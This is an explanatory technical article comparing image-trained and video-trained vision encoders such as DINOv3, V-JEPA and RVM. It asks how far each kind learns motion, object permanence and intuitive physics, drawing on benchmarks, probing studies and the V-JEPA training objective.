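# Learning from Still Images and from Video: What Vision Models Gain in Physical and Temporal Understanding

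## What a still image leaves out and how the question is tested

A vision model is a program that learns to extract information from pictures. Its encoder turns an image or a clip into lists of numbers, called features, which other parts use to name objects, estimate depth, answer questions or steer a robot. Many of the most widely used encoders learned from large collections of separate photographs, with no information about the order of events. These image-trained models recognise the contents of a picture very well, but researchers disagree about whether they can also learn how objects move and act on one another, and that objects persist when hidden. Some hold that this knowledge requires a video-trained model, which learns from clips and has a training objective that depends on how frames follow one another.

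The best-known case for video comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun on how machines might learn as efficiently as animals do. LeCun proposes that common sense rests on world models, which predict how a scene will change, in some cases given an action, and that infants build theirs mostly by watching. He sketches an order of learning. When the head moves, near things shift more than far ones, which makes depth obvious. Depth makes it obvious that there are separate objects and that one can hide another. Infants then learn that objects move smoothly and do not vanish or teleport, and they build on this to learn about stability, gravity and inertia. Most of these steps depend on seeing something change. LeCun also finds text and reward signals insufficient, so the claim about still images is more an implication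 of his argument than its main point.

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, repeat that babies learn almost entirely by observation. In an April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) was still asking why AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table. Moezzi, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Video LLMs Must Not Ignore the Pixel Dynamics in Plain Sight*, similarly criticize chatbots that accept video for relying mainly on conspicuous static cues, when the meaning of an event often lies in how states change. LeCun has also conceded, in a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

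### The frame-order argument

A clip is a sequence of frames, $v = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, and playing it backwards gives $(x_T, \dots, x_1)$. The reversed clip contains exactly the same frames, as does every other reordering, and a 16-frame clip has about 21 trillion possible orderings. A learner that receives the frames as an unordered set gets the same input for all of them, so it has to give the same answer. If half the clips in a test run forwards and the other half are the same clips reversed, the learner will score 50% at telling them apart, however good its features are.

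The same reasoning applies to training. If someone reversed every film and then cut the films into stills, the set of stills would be identical to the set cut from the originals. Training on either set would produce the same model, so the model could not have learned whether cups fall and shatter or fragments rise and form cups.

Price and Damen (2019) point out in *Retro-Actions* that, without their order, the frames of someone opening a jar are indistinguishable from the frames of someone closing one. Of the 174 action classes in Something-Something, a large collection of short clips of people handling objects, 34 keep their label when the clip is reversed and 32 turn into another class on the list, as when covering something becomes uncovering it. Another 28 become a believable action that is not on the list. The remaining 80 become unrealistic, as when a thrown object rises from the floor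 by itself. For the first two groups, Price and Damen showed people pairs of forward and reversed clips and asked which was the better example of the action. The preference fell outside the range they allowed for chance in only two of those classes. For the 80 unrealistic classes, viewers can tell the direction only if they already know which way such events run, which is the knowledge in dispute.

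A moving ball illustrates what a still image leaves out. If the ball's centre is at pixel 100 in one frame and pixel 108 in the next, in a video with 8 frames a second, it has moved 8 pixels in 0.125 seconds, or 64 pixels a second to the right. With the frames swapped, it moves at the same speed to the left. Without the frame rate, its speed is unknown, because at 24 frames a second the same two frames would mean 192 pixels a second. A third frame adds acceleration. If the ball is at pixel 114 in that frame, its speed has dropped to 48 pixels a second, an acceleration of −128 pixels per second squared, so something must be slowing it. Reversing the frames also reverses apparent cause and effect. If one ball strikes a resting ball and stops while the second rolls away, the reversed video shows the second ball arriving and setting the first in motion.

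A model given the frames in order may still not make this calculation. Stanford HAI's *AI Can’t Do Physics Well* (2026) describes a benchmark on which current models struggle with basic estimates of size, speed and distance from video. Converting pixels to metres also requires a known length in the scene, which the stills and the clip may both lack.

The argument needs a slight qualification. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a learner with all the frames of one clip could often line them up by similarity (100, 108, 114), but it couldn't tell whether that order or its reverse was correct. A photograph collection seldom allows even that, because it usually holds one picture of each scene.

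### What photographs and captions supply anyway

Real photographs contain more clues about motion than a diagram of a ball. A moving object blurs while the shutter is open. At 64 pixels a second and an exposure of a sixteenth of a second, the ball leaves a streak 4 pixels long. The streak shows the ball's speed and line of travel, but an even streak doesn't show which way along that line the ball moved. A runner's posture can show direction, because runners lean and face the way they are going. A gap between a ball and its shadow shows that the ball is in the air. Price and Damen found that motion blur affected their models when they trained on reversed clips, so a network can pick up such traces.

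Cues to motion in a still image, such as a runner's lean, help only a learner that knows what they indicate. A model trained only on still images can learn that leaning bodies appear with running shoes and race tracks, but not that the lean shows where the runner will be a second later, because a world in which time ran backwards would produce the same images.

Captions can close some of that gap. A photograph captioned "boy throws ball to dog" comes with a verb, a direction and a cause, so the order of events is supplied in words by someone who knows how throwing works. Such knowledge can help put images in order. In *Learning Temporal Dynamics from Cycles in Narrated Video* (2021), classifiers trained to order shuffled pairs of frames did better when the frames showed related states of one process, because one direction of change was then more likely than the other. The classifiers had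 to learn which direction was more likely from training examples with a known order. Captions might supply similar information, but how much is uncertain. LeCun objects that much common-sense knowledge appears in no text at all.

The most consequential reply accepts the frame-order argument but proposes that an image-trained encoder could describe each frame and a temporal module, which combines the features of successive frames, could learn about time afterwards. Orlova, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026) built such a system in *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models*. They kept an image-trained encoder frozen (unchanged) and trained only a recurrent module, which carries a running summary from frame to frame. Across several video tasks, the system performed similarly to a model whose two parts had learned together from about 8.4 million clips. Orlova and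 colleagues still expect that the temporal module will need its own large-scale video training to overtake the best video models on every task. The results suggest that the encoder does not need to hold the knowledge of time, but they are not evidence that still images are enough, because the system also learned from ordered frames.

Many tests built from video also require little understanding of time. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two versions of a video chatbot kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after the researchers shuffled the frames, probably because the models guess the event from isolated frames and from what usually happens. A good score on a "video" benchmark therefore may not show that a model understands motion. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) proposes two subtractions. Accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on a single frame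 gives the part of the score that needs several frames, and accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on shuffled frames gives the part that needs their order. *TimeBlind* (2026) requires both, since GPT-5 fell to about chance when it received one frame and again when it received the frames shuffled. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using clips in which each frame looks like noise and a shape exists only in the changes between frames.

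### How models learn from images and from video

Pretraining is the first, large-scale training of a model, before anyone adapts it to a task. Image pretraining takes three common forms. In the oldest, people label each photograph ("dog", "bus"), and the model learns to output the label. A second uses captions. CLIP, a widely copied model, learned to place a picture's features close to those of its own caption and far from those of other pictures' captions.

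The third form needs no human description. DINOv2, the image-trained model that recurs most often in these comparisons, learns by matching views of one picture. The training program makes several altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops. One copy of the network, the teacher, assigns its version to a set of learned categories, and a second copy, the student, predicts that assignment from another version. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student, so the two improve together. This task produces features that describe what the versions share, mostly the identity and layout of things. DINOv2 adds a second task in which the student predicts the assignments of hidden patches.

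Video offers three main methods, and Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, set them out side by side:

- **Pixel reconstruction.** The program hides patches of the clip, often across several frames, and the model fills in their colours. The error is the average squared difference between the guessed and the true pixels. VideoMAE is the standard example.
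- **Latent prediction.** The program again hides parts of the clip, but the model has to predict their features. An encoder processes the visible part, a predictor estimates the features of the hidden part, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the correct answer from the complete clip. The error is the distance between the two lists of numbers. V-JEPA, from Meta, works this way.
- **Generation.** In the diffusion version, the program mixes the clip with random noise, $x_t = a_t x_0 + (1 - a_t)\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean clip, $\epsilon$ the noise and $a_t$ the share of clean signal. The model learns to recover the clean clip at every noise level. Starting from pure noise, it can then produce new video.

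Researchers also disagree about whether models should predict pixels or features. LeCun argues that nobody can predict every pixel of a future frame: the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind, ripples on a pond. Dawid and LeCun explain that a model limited to one prediction does best by averaging the possibilities, which produces a blur. Latent prediction, which predicts features instead of pixels, lets the encoder drop unpredictable details. But the encoder could drop everything, because producing the same numbers for every clip would make prediction trivially easy. These methods therefore need some safeguard against that collapse.

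Each of the three objectives also has a version for single images, with patches hidden or noise added in one picture. So when a video-trained model beats an image-trained one, the cause may be the video, the objective or some other difference between the models. Englert and Dubbelman note that the original models differ in both data and size. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and has 1.1 billion parameters, while V-JEPA learned from 2 million videos and has about 630 million. For their own study, they trained every method on the same videos for 80,000 updates, using single frames for the image methods and clips for the video methods. This isolates the objective far better than comparing released models does, though the models received much less training than the originals.

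### Surprise scores and probes

Two kinds of test recur in this field. The first, violation of expectation, comes from developmental psychology and tests intuitive physics, the everyday expectation that objects persist, move continuously and do not pass through one another. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* describes a classic version in which an infant sees a glass of water on a desk, then a board that hides it. The board moves towards the glass and keeps going as though the glass were not there. Many six-month-olds react with surprise, which suggests that they have object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when out of sight. Researchers usually measure surprise by how long the infant looks, and compare this with how long the infant looks at a matched event that is physically possible. They often show similar scenes beforehand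 so that a preference for one display is not mistaken for surprise.

Google DeepMind (2022) adapted the method for AI models using a set of synthetic videos. In the version used in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts the features of the next frames from the past ones, and the encoder computes the features of the actual next frames. The surprise score is the distance between the two. For each pair of possible and impossible clips, the model passes if the impossible clip gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50%.

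Matching the clips matters because a busy scene produces large errors whether or not anything impossible happens. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of four clips. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The impossible clips are the ones where the ball rolls straight on despite the brick or changes course without one. A model whose error rises whenever a ball swerves will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong.

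The test needs no labels and no extra training, so it is hard to prepare a model specifically to pass it. It only works on models that make predictions. An image encoder on its own does not predict the next frame, and researchers have to question chatbots in words instead. The relevant events must also fit within the short stretch of video that the model can process at once. A high score may not reflect physical understanding, because, as *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* points out, a teleporting object also breaks the ordinary low-level statistics of motion.

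The second kind of test is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen features to find out what information it can read from them. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the Something-Something dataset to tell forward clips from reversed ones. They then tested the probes on a benchmark from *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), which consists largely of events with an obvious direction, such as falls and explosions.

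| Features or viewer | Correct on forward or backward |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 (image-trained) | 50.0% |
| V-JEPA, larger version (video-trained) | 88.8% |
| Humans | 89.2% |

The contrast is weaker evidence about still images than it appears. Han and colleagues describe the probe as taking a weighted sum over the features of all frames, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so a clip and its reversal give the probe the same total. By the frame-order argument, the probe should therefore perform at chance, whatever the features contain. A probe that received the frames in sequence might do better.

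The probe used on V-JEPA learned from labelled examples which clips ran forwards, so the encoder only had to preserve the order of the frames in a form the probe could read. It did not have to represent the fact that explosions spread outwards. A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it.

### Registering motion, having expectations, and acting

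Much of the disagreement about video comes from treating three questions as one, and the ball example can help distinguish them. The first is whether a model registers motion, meaning that its features differ between a ball moving right at 64 pixels a second and one moving left. Probes and forward-or-backward tests address this.

The next question is whether the model has expectations about objects. If the ball rolls at a steady speed behind a screen that stretches from pixel 120 to pixel 184, it should reappear after one second, or eight frames. A model could register the motion perfectly and still produce no larger error when the ball never comes out than when it does. Violation of expectation is the natural test, and it requires some memory of the ball during those eight frames.

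A model may also need to predict in order to act. To stop the ball at pixel 204, a robot has to place a paddle there 1.5 seconds after the ball passes pixel 108, so it must know how its motors will move the paddle. Recognising that a missing ball is odd does not help with this. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) test these stages separately in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*. They first measured how frozen encoders responded to reversed clips, for instance whether "pushing" became "pulling". For planning in a simulated robot environment, they then had to train a separate predictor that took the robot's actions as input. The encoders trained by latent prediction did best at both. However, all the encoders in the main comparison had learned from video, so the result compares video training objectives and does not show how learning from video compares with learning from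 stills.

Even those who favour video have not settled whether watching is enough for that last ability. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026) asks whether a system can understand the world without ever interacting with it. LeCun argues in his position paper that the laws of motion can, in principle, be learned from observation alone. He lists five ways of gathering information: receiving a stream passively, directing one's attention within it, watching others act, moving one's own sensors, and acting on the world. The main open question, he writes, is how much a machine can learn by observing and how much it can learn only by moving or acting.

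## Image and video encoders compared on motion tasks

Researchers tend to use the same few tasks to compare how well image-trained and video-trained models register motion. Orlova and colleagues used five, which differ considerably in how much they depend on time.

In action recognition, the model chooses which of 174 labels describes the action in a Something-Something clip. The score is the percentage of clips it labels correctly. Carreira, Gokay and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling 4D Representations* that shuffling the frames leads to very poor results on these clips.

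The object tracking task uses driving videos from the Waymo Open dataset. The model receives a box around an object in the first frame and must predict the box in every later frame. The score is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted one is 2 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, which gives a score of 67 out of 100.

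Point tracking requires more precision. The model receives the positions of points in the first frame and must report where each one goes and whether it is visible. A position counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true one, and the score averages the results for distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. If a ball moves 8 pixels a frame, a model that leaves every point where it started will be 24 pixels off after three frames, which is wrong at all five distances. Orlova and colleagues trained for this task on computer-generated clips and tested on real ones.

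The other two tasks concern geometry. In depth estimation, an error of 0.09 means the predicted distances are off by 9% on average. In camera-movement estimation, the model estimates how far a car-mounted camera travelled between consecutive frames, and the error is in millimetres. A single photograph contains many clues to depth but very few to the camera's movement.

### Image features with only a readout

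To use frozen features for a task, researchers train a readout, a small network that turns the features into answers. Carreira and colleagues trained the same readouts on image and video encoders and marked each frame's features with the frame's position in the clip. In principle, this lets the readout use the order of the frames, so the comparison is fairer to image models than Han and colleagues' forward-or-backward probe, which summed over the frames.

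The image models still did badly. On point tracking, the largest DINOv2 scored 39.9, while a video-trained model about a fiftieth of its size scored 75.9. In estimating camera movement, a smaller DINOv2 made errors about five times as large as those of a similar-sized V-JEPA. DINOv2 beat V-JEPA only on depth and on Kinetics, a collection of action clips in which the appearance of the scene is often enough to identify the action. Carreira and colleagues concluded that "image models are not competitive" and called the lack of temporal representation in the encoder an insurmountable problem. Unfreezing the encoders and training them briefly did not change the ranking. The smaller DINOv2 rose to 48.3 on point tracking, but V-JEPA scored 76.0.

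The study's own video-trained models, called 4DS, learned by reconstructing pixels in 170 million web videos. Between the smallest model and the largest, which has 22 billion parameters, action recognition accuracy on Something-Something rose from 39.9% to 68.2%, and camera error fell by two thirds. The smallest model was well behind DINOv2 on action recognition, even though it tracked points about twice as well. Performance on Something-Something therefore also depends on recognizing objects, so it is a less pure test of motion than point tracking.

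Orlova and colleagues found a similar pattern with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. With only a readout, the frozen image encoder scored 55.9 on actions and 38.6 on points, compared with 62.7 and 70.5 for VideoMAE. The action gap can shrink further with a larger encoder. *DINOv3* (2025), the technical report on that model, gives 70.1% for a 7-billion-parameter version with a four-layer readout, though it still identifies the newer V-JEPA 2 as the strong model on this dataset. The four-layer readout may also partly function as a temporal module.

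### How the temporal module works

Orlova and colleagues mainly compare against RVM, a video-trained model introduced in *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (Zoran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025). RVM suits the comparison because it has two separable parts, an encoder that processes each frame by itself and a recurrent core that combines the results. During training, RVM receives four consecutive frames, plus about 5% of the patches of a frame from 4 to 48 frames later, and has to reconstruct that later frame's pixels. The encoder and core are trained together on about 2 billion samples drawn from video clips.

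Zoran and colleagues also trained small versions of RVM with one, two or four input frames, keeping everything else the same. Action recognition accuracy rose from 41.0% to 47.2% to 52.3% on Something-Something but stayed between 39% and 40% on Kinetics. Estimating velocity takes two frames and acceleration three, so these results are consistent with the gain coming from motion. Even the one-frame version learned by predicting a later frame, so the experiment isolates the effect of motion in the input, not of video training as a whole.

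Orlova and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen and put several recurrent modules on top of it in turn. The one with the best overall average, GatedMambaMix, works like this:

1. DINOv3 processes one frame and produces features for each small patch of it. The system collects them at four depths of the network, because early layers keep fine detail that later ones may lose. Small trained networks adjust the four sets, and the module receives their average.
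2. Self-attention updates each patch with information from the other patches in the same frame.
3. A recurrent component called Mamba combines each patch with its running summary, or state, of what was at that place in earlier frames. In the simplest version of such a component, the new state is $s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t$ and the output is $y_t = C s_t$, where $x_t$ is the current input and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned. Mamba makes $B$ and $C$ depend on the input, so it can retain some information and discard the rest.
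4. A gate mixes the features from before and after step 3. If these are $z$ and $\tilde z$, the result is $(1-g)\,z + g\,\tilde z$, with each value of $g$ between 0 and 1. Where $g$ is near 0, the history has little effect.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat over several layers, and the readout produces the answer.

Even a simple state can distinguish leftward from rightward motion. Suppose the state is the average of its previous value and the ball's current position. If the state is 100 and the ball moves to 108, the new state is 104 and the ball is 4 pixels to its right. If the state is 108 and the ball moves to 100, the new state is again 104, but the ball is 4 pixels to its left. Both cases use the same two frames in opposite order. The real module works on features instead of positions, but it has the same kind of information.

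All encoders in the following comparison are frozen, and the readout can use every frame of the clip.

| Encoder | Trained on top | Actions | Boxes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (image-trained) | Readout | 55.9 | 78.8 | 38.6 |
| VideoMAE (video-trained) | Readout | 62.7 | 74.9 | 70.5 |
| V-JEPA (video-trained) | Readout | 66.0 | 73.3 | 67.1 |
| RVM (video-trained) | Readout | 66.7 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
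| DINOv3 (image-trained) | Temporal module and readout | 66.4 | 94.9 | 73.3 |

The module adds 10.5 points on actions and nearly doubles the point-tracking score without any change to the encoder. Features of separate frames therefore contain enough detail to recover motion, provided that a module on top of the encoder can learn to compare them. The problem that Carreira and colleagues called insurmountable does not lie in the image features themselves.

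### Which part benefits from video

Orlova and colleagues then tested whether an image-trained encoder is as good a starting point as a video-trained one. They compared RVM's encoder, without the rest of RVM, with four image-trained encoders. They froze all five and trained a new GatedMambaMix module for each in the same way. This test and the ones below use a stricter streaming set-up, in which the readout receives only the module's output for the current frame, so any information about earlier frames has to come through the module.

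On action recognition, DINOv3 scored 66.9, DINOv2 65.6, RVM's encoder 62.7, and an older encoder trained on labelled photographs 61.6. All four image encoders beat RVM's on box tracking and on depth estimation, where DINOv3's error was 0.089 and RVM's was 0.122. RVM's encoder scored highest on point tracking, with 71.1, but the others were within 3.3 of it. *Where Do We (Not) Need Temporal Context in Low-Resource Video Task Adaptation?* (2026) also found that DINOv3 did better than video encoders on mainly spatial tasks.

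This is good evidence that the part of a model that describes single frames doesn't need to be trained on video, but weaker evidence that images are better training data. The image encoders were trained on far larger and more varied datasets, and DINOv3 at this size was distilled from a larger model. RVM's encoder was also used without the recurrent core it was trained with, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

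To test the temporal module, Orlova and colleagues put RVM's core on both encoders, starting it from either its pretrained weights or random ones. They then trained the core and the readout on each task. The first row below is the original RVM with only a new readout. For depth and camera movement, lower numbers are better.

| System (streaming test) | Actions | Boxes | Points | Depth error | Camera error (mm) |
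|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVM, core left frozen | 46.9 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 0.129 | 36.0 |
| RVM encoder, new core | 62.0 | 78.3 | 68.4 | 0.124 | 38.7 |
| RVM encoder, pretrained core | 71.5 | 83.4 | 74.0 | 0.092 | 17.8 |
| DINOv3, new core | 67.1 | 85.7 | 63.7 | 0.090 | 29.4 |
| DINOv3, pretrained core | 68.4 | 86.8 | 68.6 | 0.087 | 24.6 |

With RVM's own encoder, pretraining the core on video adds 9.5 points on actions and more than halves the camera error. The best and worst encoders in the swap differed by only 5.3 points on actions, so for that task pretraining the core on video mattered more than the choice of encoder. These results fit poorly with Orlova and colleagues' claim that the quality of the spatial encoder is the dominant factor.

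Orlova and colleagues also describe the core's knowledge of motion as partly independent of the encoder, because the core helps DINOv3 too. The benefit varies by task. On point tracking, pretraining adds 4.9 points for DINOv3 and 5.6 for RVM. On actions, it adds 1.3 points for DINOv3 but 9.5 for RVM, and it reduces DINOv3's camera error by less than a quarter as much as RVM's. DINOv3 might gain less because it starts from a higher level on actions, or because the core learned to interpret a different encoder's features. Pretraining the core on video with DINOv3 as its encoder would help decide between these explanations, but Orlova and colleagues left that for future work.

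### Whether the comparison is fair

The DINOv3 system performs about as well as RVM in the first table, but it received more task-specific training. The video models received only a readout, trained for 40,000 steps. The DINOv3 system received a readout and a temporal module of roughly 100 million parameters, trained together for 100,000 steps on labelled video from each task. The temporal module therefore learned about motion from the same kind of clips used to test it.

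In the streaming results, RVM with a frozen core gets 46.9% on actions, and Orlova and colleagues report that DINOv3 with a module beats it by over 20 points. When RVM's core can also adapt to the task, it reaches 71.5%, ahead of every DINOv3 system. It also leads on points and camera movement, while DINOv3 keeps its lead on boxes and depth. RVM, which was pretrained on video, is therefore best on the three tasks that depend most on motion, and the image encoder is best where a good description of each frame helps most. RVM did have the advantage of a training collection that included Something-Something videos, though without their labels.

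The scores that Orlova and colleagues compare may also come from different versions of the tests. No public code existed for the tests that Carreira and Zoran and their colleagues had used, so Orlova and colleagues rebuilt them. Yet their action and box scores for VideoMAE, V-JEPA and RVM are identical to those in the earlier papers. They also list action and box scores for a 4DS model, but no point-tracking score, because its trained weights were not public. This suggests that they copied the rivals' action and box scores and ran only the point tracking themselves. If so, part of the lead on boxes, 94.9 against about 75, may come from differences between two versions of the test. DINOv3 scores 78.8 on boxes even without a temporal module, which would put a plain image encoder ahead of all the video models, whereas DINOv2 scores 51.7.

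Point tracking has the opposite difficulty. Zoran and colleagues report 78.3 for VideoMAE and 77.3 for RVM, compared with 70.5 and 68.1 in the rebuilt test. The DINOv3 system's 73.3 is higher than both models' scores in the rebuilt test but lower than those Zoran and colleagues report. The comparison may still be sound within the rebuilt test, but a lead of about three points is weak support for a general conclusion.

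A model can still handle motion fairly well without large-scale video pretraining if it has a good encoder and a small amount of task-specific video to train on. With a quarter of the Something-Something training set, the DINOv3 system classified 56.5% of actions correctly.

### Learning motion apart from appearance

If knowledge of motion can sit in a separate module, it might be possible to train that module without pictures. *The Time Machine* (Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara, 2026) does this with a model called TIME. Its input is a 32 by 32 grid of points and their paths over 24 frames. The training program hides three quarters of the paths, and the model fills them in from the rest. All the training data, about 140 hours, came from a physics simulator in which simple shapes collide.

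Skackauskas and colleagues tested features from TIME, V-JEPA 2 and RVM on 14 pairs of opposite actions from Something-Something, such as moving something up and moving it down. A simple classifier was right 88.5% of the time with TIME's features, 89.4% with those of V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video, and 81.9% with RVM's. On simulated collisions, TIME was better than V-JEPA 2 at identifying when the first one happened (75.0 against 58.9) but worse at counting them (61.4 against 77.8). The timing result somewhat overstates TIME's ability, since TIME was trained on colliding shapes.

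Adding TIME's features to DINOv3's raised accuracy on the full Something-Something test by 12.7 points, to 34.6%, while adding them to V-JEPA 2's raised it by 0.2, to 50.0%. The scores are low because the classifier received only an average over each clip. On Ego-Exo4D, which covers fine-grained steps in cooking, bicycle repair and health tasks, both models gained more than 10 points, so V-JEPA 2 evidently misses some of the motion that matters too.

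The 140 hours do not include the video used to train the separate tracking program that TIME relies on to extract point paths from real videos. Image encoders did worst at following points from frame to frame, and in TIME the tracking program has already done this before the model starts. The study still shows that a model can learn a good deal about the direction and timing of events from very little data when it does not have to learn what things look like.

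Yeh, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *TT-VidT*, came closer to the step that Orlova and colleagues had postponed. They added a temporal path to an encoder initialized from DINOv3 and trained the whole system on about 1.7 million unlabelled clips. The model has to reconstruct each later frame from the full features of the first frame and a small set of "motion tokens". The first frame already supplies the scene's appearance, so the tokens are mostly useful for encoding what has changed since.

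Yeh and colleagues compared 24 combinations of architecture and training objective on the same clips and training schedule. Only models with both the temporal path and the reconstruction task reached the best results on motion tasks. When the researchers mirrored the motion in a clip or played it backwards, their model kept its original answer on only 1% of clips, while competing methods kept theirs on 9% to 43%. Their model scored a modest 25.9% on Something-Something after a short training run. Some competitors started from scratch instead of from DINOv3, so part of the lead over them may come from DINOv3's training on photographs. The encoder's weights could also change during training, so the study does not show whether a frozen encoder would have been enough.

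### Animals, weather and social scenes

The tasks so far mostly involve everyday objects and traffic. *SCIVID* (Hasson, Luc and colleagues, 2025) tests frozen encoders with trained readouts on scientific video, where the advantage of video training varies a lot from task to task.

The advantage of video models over image models is largest in tracking points on animal tissue during surgery. A large 4DS video model was accurate 51.3% of the time, compared with about 20% for the two DINOv2 image models. Hasson and colleagues got 28.0% without any encoder, just by shrinking the frames. In recognising mouse behaviour, the image models did as well as any video model. The scores for individual behaviours help explain this. DINOv2 was better than VideoPrism, a video model that also learned from text, at recognising mounting (0.92 against 0.82), which people can often identify from one frame, but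 worse at recognising attacks (0.85 against 0.89), which are fast.

For weather forecasting, the input is a series of maps at 12-hour intervals. The gap between DINOv2 and the video models is smaller here than Hasson and colleagues suggest when they write that DINOv2 "lags far behind". In predicting geopotential, a standard measure of the height of a pressure level, the two DINOv2 models had errors of 627 and 658, while the video models ranged from 594 to 646. The larger DINOv2 had a lower error than both versions of VideoPrism.

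Hasson and colleagues also retrained the readout for a 4DS model on clips with shuffled frames. Performance fell most on tissue tracking, then on weather, and only a little on animal behaviour. Shuffling made no difference beyond noise to predictions of a typhoon's central pressure from satellite images. Yet DINOv2 was the weakest encoder on typhoons, with an error of 6.3 hectopascals against 3.8 to 5.0 for the video models. That disadvantage can hardly come from missing temporal order, so a video model's lead on a video task is not always due to better temporal understanding.

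Image and video models also compare unevenly at predicting how people respond to social scenes. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used 250 three-second clips of people acting together. They had human ratings of each clip, such as how far apart the people were or whether they were communicating, and brain scans of four people who watched the clips. For each of 348 image models and 8 video models, they used 200 clips to fit a linear formula predicting the ratings and brain responses from the model's features, then tested it on the other 50.

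On average, the video models better predicted activity in several regions on the side of the brain, including MT, which responds to motion, and one that responds to bodies. They had no significant advantage in early visual cortex. They predicted most of the ratings no better than image models did, except those for communication and for the emotional tone and intensity of the scene. Language models that received only written descriptions of the clips best predicted the social and action ratings. Judging what people are doing together seems to need something that neither kind of vision model supplies, although the instruction to describe "actions and interactions" may have helped the language models.

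The brain result fits the idea that video training captures motion, but the study's design cannot rule out other explanations. The video models had trained on Kinetics, a collection of human action videos, and none of the image models had, so familiarity with people in action could explain some of the difference. Garcia and colleagues also averaged each image model's features over seven frames, which removes the frames' order. They got almost identical results with a single frame. They did not test an image encoder with a temporal module, the combination that did so well in Orlova and colleagues' tests.

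## V-JEPA and physically impossible videos

V-JEPA, Meta's latent-prediction model, provides the best-known evidence that training on video can give a model expectations about objects as well as a record of their motion. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a way to learn useful features and compared it with image-trained models on standard tasks. V-JEPA scored 71.4% on Something-Something, against 50.6% for DINOv2, and 82.0% on Kinetics, against 83.4% for DINOv2. The following year, Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on pairs of possible and impossible videos without further training.

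### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA learned from its 2 million videos without labels or text. They came from Something-Something, Kinetics and HowTo100M, a large collection of tutorial videos from YouTube. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and cuts it into patches that are 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. A clip of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 patches.
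2. It hides about 90% of the patches. The hidden areas are large blocks that stay in the same place for the whole clip, since otherwise the model could fill a gap by copying from neighbouring frames.
3. The encoder processes the visible patches and produces features for each.
4. The predictor, a smaller network, receives these features together with the position and time of every hidden patch. It estimates the hidden patches' features.
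5. The target encoder, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the correct answers.
6. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error, then moves the target encoder slightly towards the encoder.

The error, or loss, is

$L = \lVert P(E(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ the hidden part and $\Delta_y$ its position. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $\bar{E}$ the target encoder. The double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the predicted features are (0.2, 0.9) and the correct ones are (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient", which means the program treats the correct features as fixed and never adjusts the target encoder to make them easier to predict.

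The target encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ follow the encoder's weights $\theta$ by the rule $\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$. At the start of training $\alpha$ is 0.998, so each step moves the target encoder 0.2% of the way to the encoder. These slow updates are V-JEPA's safeguard against collapse, and Bardes and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why they work. When error is measured by absolute differences, the best prediction for an uncertain feature is its median, so even an ideal predictor has an error equal to the feature's typical spread around that median. The encoder can reduce this spread only by keeping more information about its input. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that the slow updates keep the predictor close to ideal. The slow updates are not essential, however. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li et al., 2026) used a frozen target encoder instead, and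 its models outperformed the encoders of the later V-JEPA 2.

### From prediction error to surprise score

During training, the hidden part is a region of the picture. Garrido and colleagues hide the future instead. The encoder receives the first $C$ frames of a short window, called the context, and the predictor estimates the features of the next $M$ frames. The surprise score at time $t$ is the same kind of error as before:

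$S_t = \lVert P(E(V_{t:t+C})) - \bar{E}(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1$

$V$ is the video, and the comparison covers only the $M$ future frames. The window then slides forward two frames and the calculation repeats. The video's score is the average or the maximum of all the $S_t$. V-JEPA was not trained on this exact task, because its hidden blocks lasted the whole clip and some patches were visible at every moment.

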